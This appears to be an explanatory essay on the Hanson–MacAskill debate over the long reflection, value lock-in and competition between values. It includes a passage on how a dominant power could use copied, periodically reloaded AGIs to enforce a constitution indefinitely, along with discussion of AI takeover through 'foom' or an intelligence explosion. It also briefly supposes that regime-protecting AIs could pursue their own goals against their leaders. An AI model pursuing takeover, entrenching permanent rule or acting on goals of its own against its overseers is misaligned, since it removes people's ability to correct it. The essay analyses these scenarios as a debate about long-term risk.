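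MacAskill has changed the proposal in ways that matter to Hanson's argument, though his viatopia essay, which Forethought published on 7 January 2026, does not mention Hanson. He now treats the long reflection as one option among several. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he also suggests that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time". He therefore considers it unwise to require that a viatopia last long.

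This weakens Hanson's second premise, that a regime would have to hold off change for centuries. It weakens his fourth, about habituation, even more, because a five-year reflection is too short for anyone to grow up under it.

The first premise is stronger than it looks. Hanson's "few decades" describes how quickly small choices add up today, and superintelligence would probably speed up change as well as thought. If it packed a century of ordinary change into five years, a five-year reflection would have to hold back as much change as a hundred-year reflection would now. The shorter timetable helps only if reflection speeds up more than everything else.

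Hanson's third premise, the need for strong global coordination, also still partly holds, although governments might manage a brief wait with a temporary agreement. Under unanimity, each bloc would also keep its veto. In the illustration with 20 blocs, monthly votes would cut the average wait from 870 years to about seven. But few blocs would reconsider from scratch every month, and one that benefited from the pause could keep blocking its end. Fast machines might not shorten the time people need to accept the machines' conclusions, a difficulty Goldstein and Salib raise about handing the reflection to AI.

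Under MacAskill's definition of viatopia, a risk of permanent stagnation counts against a society but does not necessarily disqualify it. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 70 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 30 per cent chance of a static world worth 1 has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 1 = 63.3, so it qualifies despite the risk of stagnation.

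He also lists features that a viatopia might need, including open options and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures. These can conflict, because rules that prevent a coup may also stop citizens from changing the system. He mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", which would ease the conflict. Communities would pursue different ideals, anyone could leave, and no community could impose its ideals on the rest. People could leave a static community without winning a vote, and could see how others lived before deciding. Somebody would still have to guarantee the right to leave, and that guarantor might be as hard to remove as any other world authority.

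Stocker wondered why anyone would want to stop reflecting, and one reader of MacAskill's essay hopes nobody will. The reader proposed a viatopia "all the way down", in which society gives only provisional answers to the question of how to live, "even eons onwards". Unlike Hanson's static world, this one would keep evolving, but it would never reach the point at which Ord wants humanity to act on what it has learned.

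## Central control, competition and value lock-in

Hanson returned to the subject on 16 August 2022, the day MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he agreed with most of the book, including its call for more experiments with policies and institutions. But he thought MacAskill had mixed up two ways in which values might stop changing:

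- Takeover: a lasting power with stable values gains control of the world and lets nobody depart from them.
- Competition: in a stable environment, rival groups compete until the fittest values become the most common.

MacAskill wants to guard against the second by creating enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson replies that an authority this strong might bring about the first. He has the same worry about "global mobs", by which he seems to mean worldwide social pressure with no government behind it. He expects competition to make values converge eventually, but guesses that central regulation would make them converge much faster.

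In his 2021 post, Hanson asked whether people could end a long reflection. His criticism in the review is broader and applies even to an authority that only stops large countries from absorbing small ones. He says MacAskill "doesn't even consider" the danger. This is a little unfair, since MacAskill lists the founding of a world government among possible lock-in events. But in the passages Hanson quotes, MacAskill does not count that danger against his own proposals.

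### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill wants to limit competition between cultures because the things that help a culture spread don't make it morally better. Cultures spread by conquering others, attracting immigrants, coping better with new environments or having more children. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he repeats an example from his book. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders had killed about 200,000 Cathars by the time the crusade ended in 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but this doesn't show whether its beliefs were right.

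MacAskill would rather people changed their minds through reason, reflection and empathy, and he thinks this requires some protection. In what he calls the "lock-in paradox", people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that without any limits, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others. If so, Hanson's two routes are not really separate, because the winner of an unrestricted competition could end it and rule permanently.

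The institutions MacAskill wants to fix in place would leave much open. He favours free speech, cultural diversity and political experiment. A critic writing in Crooked Timber (*On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023) quotes him as hoping that any values that do get locked in will be open-minded and "morally exploratory", though he would much prefer to remove the risk of lock-in altogether. He also doesn't want to preserve the values of his own society. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress.

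Hanson's charge applies to some of these proposals more than others. Each country can protect free speech on its own, but MacAskill's proposed limit on national populations, which he compares to antitrust law, would need an outside enforcer. A government can break up a company because it is far stronger than the company. An authority that could break up India or China would have to be stronger than either country, and no other body would be strong enough to break up that authority.

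MacAskill has since described how such an authority might become permanent. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use the time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, until they reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If they had a one in ten chance of losing power at each stage, they would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of lasting ten stages, a total of 10,230 years. If they also halved the risk at each successive stage, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. Ord's account of existential security applies the same arithmetic to humanity's survival.

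He adds that the world might begin by committing only to some minimal moral norms, which could "inexorably lead to more thoroughgoing lock-in over time". The institutions that would be fixed in place under his lock-in paradox look very much like such norms. He also accepts that a world government would lose an important source of pressure to change. By 2025 he had conceded much of what Hanson accused him of overlooking, though he still held that unrestricted competition is dangerous too.

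### Immortality and stable values

MacAskill's fear of a takeover centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. An AGI could copy itself to new hardware, so it would never have to die. Hanson answers that immortality guarantees neither power nor stable values. Until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly, and software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age.

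These examples show that a long life is not enough. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described something more deliberate in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), the paper behind the earlier claim that an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years. As MacAskill summarises their argument, a dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution could:

1. train an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution;
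2. give it the means to do so, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution;
3. store copies of the AGI in several places;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that the working versions still have the same goals after years of learning.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, an option no firm or nation has ever had.

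Copying can work well, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption every year, independently of the others, and caretakers repair damaged copies annually using the version that most copies share. With five copies, the chance that a majority fail in the same year is about one in 100,000, or about 9 per cent over 10,000 years. With eleven copies, the chance of a majority failing in the same year at some point over a million years is about 0.04 per cent.

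Backups protect against accidents, but every copy would share any mistake in the original goal. The scheme also requires someone to be able to give an AGI a precise goal. Hanson sees many reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that stayed fixed while the rest learned. The scheme doesn't strictly need such a module, since it compares the working versions with an unchanged original, but the original might misjudge a world its makers never imagined. Goldstein and Salib add that the AIs protecting a regime might have their own goals and come into conflict with its leaders.

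Lock-in may also require less stability than Hanson assumes. Finnveden and colleagues define it as a large fall in uncertainty about which values powerful actors will end up with. Many different values are possible before lock-in, but afterwards these actors will almost certainly stay within a much smaller set, although their values may still change within it. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence arrives. Either government might change beyond recognition, but which one dominates could still affect how good the distant future is likely to be. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", and expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century.

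Hanson's examples of changeable organisations do not rule out this weaker kind of lock-in. It is also less alarming than permanently fixed values, since a society whose values still change can correct some of its mistakes.

### Takeover

Hanson wrote that only one scenario in the book seemed remotely capable of producing a permanent world power. It comes from Bostrom, who imagined an AI quickly becoming far more capable than all of humanity combined. Hanson calls this scenario "foom" and has long been sceptical of it. MacAskill said that slower takeovers by many AIs were also possible, but Hanson complained that he did not try to show how they could lead to the same result.

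Faster AI progress turns small leads into large ones. If the capability of AI doubles every two years, a country with a six-month lead has AI about 19 per cent more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the country's AI 64 times as capable. MacAskill used this effect in 2025 to argue that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would probably leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. This was still disputed in August 2026, when Goldstein and Salib wrote that they saw no obvious path from AGI in liberal democracies to a dominant institution.

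Goldstein and Salib point out that Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance", and that nothing in history has met this description. They therefore regard lock-in as mainly a question about institutions. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming dominant, and they find it unclear why people who enjoy these protections would agree to give them up. Groups with different values might strike a bargain and have AIs enforce it for ever, but they could also use ordinary contracts and laws, whose duration they can choose.

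The historical argument is weaker if AI can multiply a small lead, since no earlier technology did so on that scale. MacAskill also describes kinds of lock-in that need no single dominant power. Two countries could sign a permanent treaty and build robots on both sides to enforce it. Or star systems might be so easy to defend that the first owners keep them indefinitely. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it, so the first claims might come early. These arrangements would fix who owns what, but the owners might still change their minds about what to do with it.

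The version of the long reflection that Hanson attacks also needs something close to a dominant institution. If Goldstein and Salib are right that liberal societies are unlikely to produce such an institution, there is less reason to fear lock-in, but a long reflection to prevent it is also less likely.

They also doubt that lock-in would be as bad as longtermists think. Markets can make people better off even when everyone is selfish, so a future with fixed, unadmirable values might still go well. They admit that this argument is less convincing if a good life consists of things like pleasure, art or friendship rather than getting what one prefers.

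Hanson's last reply on takeover is that no monopoly would be permanent. He expects that in about a billion years, any power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand through space. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out. But a billion years is a thousand times as long as the longest reflection MacAskill proposed, and so distant an end would be little comfort to anyone living under a bad regime. The argument also counts against Hanson's own 2021 warning, because the same aliens would presumably end an everlasting long reflection.

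### Deliberation and moral convergence

Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed people's values much so far, so he doubts it will in future. He concedes that more of it "probably" wouldn't hurt. If he is right, a central authority would hold back competition to make room for a process that achieves very little.

MacAskill now accepts some of this. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Moorhouse list ways liberal values could have spread without anyone reasoning better. The industrial revolution happened to start in Europe, and modern values might be less individualistic if it had started in China. Rich economies may favour liberal views. People also adopt their neighbours' views to avoid conflict and to trade more easily. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy,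 and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many countries gave up the slave trade because Britain pressed them to. But Britain itself turned against the trade only after a long campaign by abolitionists, so argument may have mattered more in starting that change than in spreading it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that future reflection would bring people to agree. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual errors and simulate what they would think after millions of years. But people would begin with different values and choose different ways of reflecting, so longer reflection could move them further apart, just as two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, might disagree about which experiences are best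 and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

People might also reject the answer. If there is a true morality, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would probably strike most people as alien, and those who expected it to be demanding could choose not to learn it. If there is none, they see little reason to expect everyone to reach the same view. Ord hoped for a lasting consensus, though he allowed that people might not agree. These arguments make consensus look unlikely however long the reflection lasts.

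Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful, because people who avoid moral arguments also give up the chance to persuade others. A visionary who retreats to the desert can protect his beliefs, but he may die there without followers. To win converts he has to stay and preach, and he may then hear something that changes his own mind. They expect this to produce progress if open exchange favours true ideas over merely catchy ones. Hanson doubts deliberation largely because he doubts that this condition holds.

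MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade than in agreement. For example, people with ordinary ideas of utopia might take the Milky Way while total utilitarians took the other reachable galaxies, so that each side got nearly everything it wanted. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill has raised his estimate of the expected value of a future in which humanity survives from under 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent.

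Trade works better when many different groups hold some power, so MacAskill and Moorhouse count the concentration of power as an obstacle to it. In that respect they agree with Hanson. But trade also creates opportunities for extortion. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover paid. Preventing this would require some kind of law, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether the parties could agree on one that would last. Even so, a law against threats would restrict people far less than a ban on irreversible change.

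### An endless reflection or an age of ems

How much risk of permanent rule is acceptable depends on what would happen otherwise. In the forum discussion of Hanson's 2021 post, one commenter agreed that a long reflection would be "rather dystopian" but thought even an endless one better than some alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity or a world of brain emulations, or ems, whose values changed drastically under editing and economic pressure. Hanson replied that he saw an unconstrained age of em "as better than an eternal long reflection".

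The blogger Scott Alexander's account of the em world helps explain why people react to it so differently. In his account, the em world has little crime, plenty of food and full employment, and its inhabitants may be very happy to work eighteen hours a day, because competition has selected people who feel that way. Hanson wrote in the same thread that this world contains much that he values, probably more than the present world does, so he does have a stake in how the future goes.

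Another participant suggested that Hanson would most like an em world with some constraints. He did not fully accept this, because he was not very confident that constraints chosen after a long reflection would improve the age of em or the ages after it. That disagreement is about facts, as is the one over how likely a long reflection is to become endless. An unregulated em world also might not stay competitive. MacAskill lists uploading, the copying of a mind into a computer, as one way for rulers to preserve their values, and an uploaded dictator could end the age of em as Hanson imagines it.

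But Hanson and his critics could settle all these questions and still disagree, because they may value the outcomes differently. Suppose a reflection that ends well is worth 100 and an endless one is worth 10. If the chance that it never ends is *p*, the reflection has an expected value of 100 − 90*p*. Someone who values the em world at 40 should prefer the reflection whenever *p* is below two-thirds, while someone who values the em world at 90 should prefer the reflection only if *p* is below one-ninth. If both put *p* at one-third, the first should choose the reflection and the second the em world.

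### Competent governance and cultural drift

Hanson has since become worried about the loss of competition even without a world government. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, posted by 19 December 2025, he judges governance partly by how adaptive, in the biological sense, it leaves a society. He thinks most societies were adaptive until a few centuries ago. Since then governments and private organisations have grown enormously, possibly because they became more competent.

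Hanson worries that a competent government lets a society function with much less competition. A custom of having very few children, for instance, could then persist for a long time before any rival culture displaced it. He calls the general problem cultural drift and thinks stronger governance could make it worse.

Hanson also hopes that stronger governance could cure drift, and he "can't actually think of a more promising solution" than futarchy, his scheme for choosing policies through betting markets. Societies that used it to pursue adaptive goals could reverse their decline, while those that used it for maladaptive goals would decline faster. He expects this greater variation in outcomes to be highly adaptive in the long run, though the transition might be painful.

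This optimism depends on there being many societies. If each of 20 independent societies had an even chance of choosing a maladaptive goal, the chance that all of them would do so would be about one in a million, compared with one in two for a single world state. Hanson's earlier point about correlated choices suggests that the chance would be higher for real societies, because they copy one another. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked what would stop a world government, which has no competitors, from corrupting futarchy's markets.

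Hanson's concern about cultural drift brings him closer to MacAskill than his 2021 post suggests. In that post he described correlated change as normal and warned against trying to prevent it, but he now calls cultural drift "our big key problem" and is looking for ways to steer it. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". MacAskill doesn't want war and collapse to determine values either, but he wants to steer culture towards what is morally right, whereas Hanson wants to steer it towards what will last.
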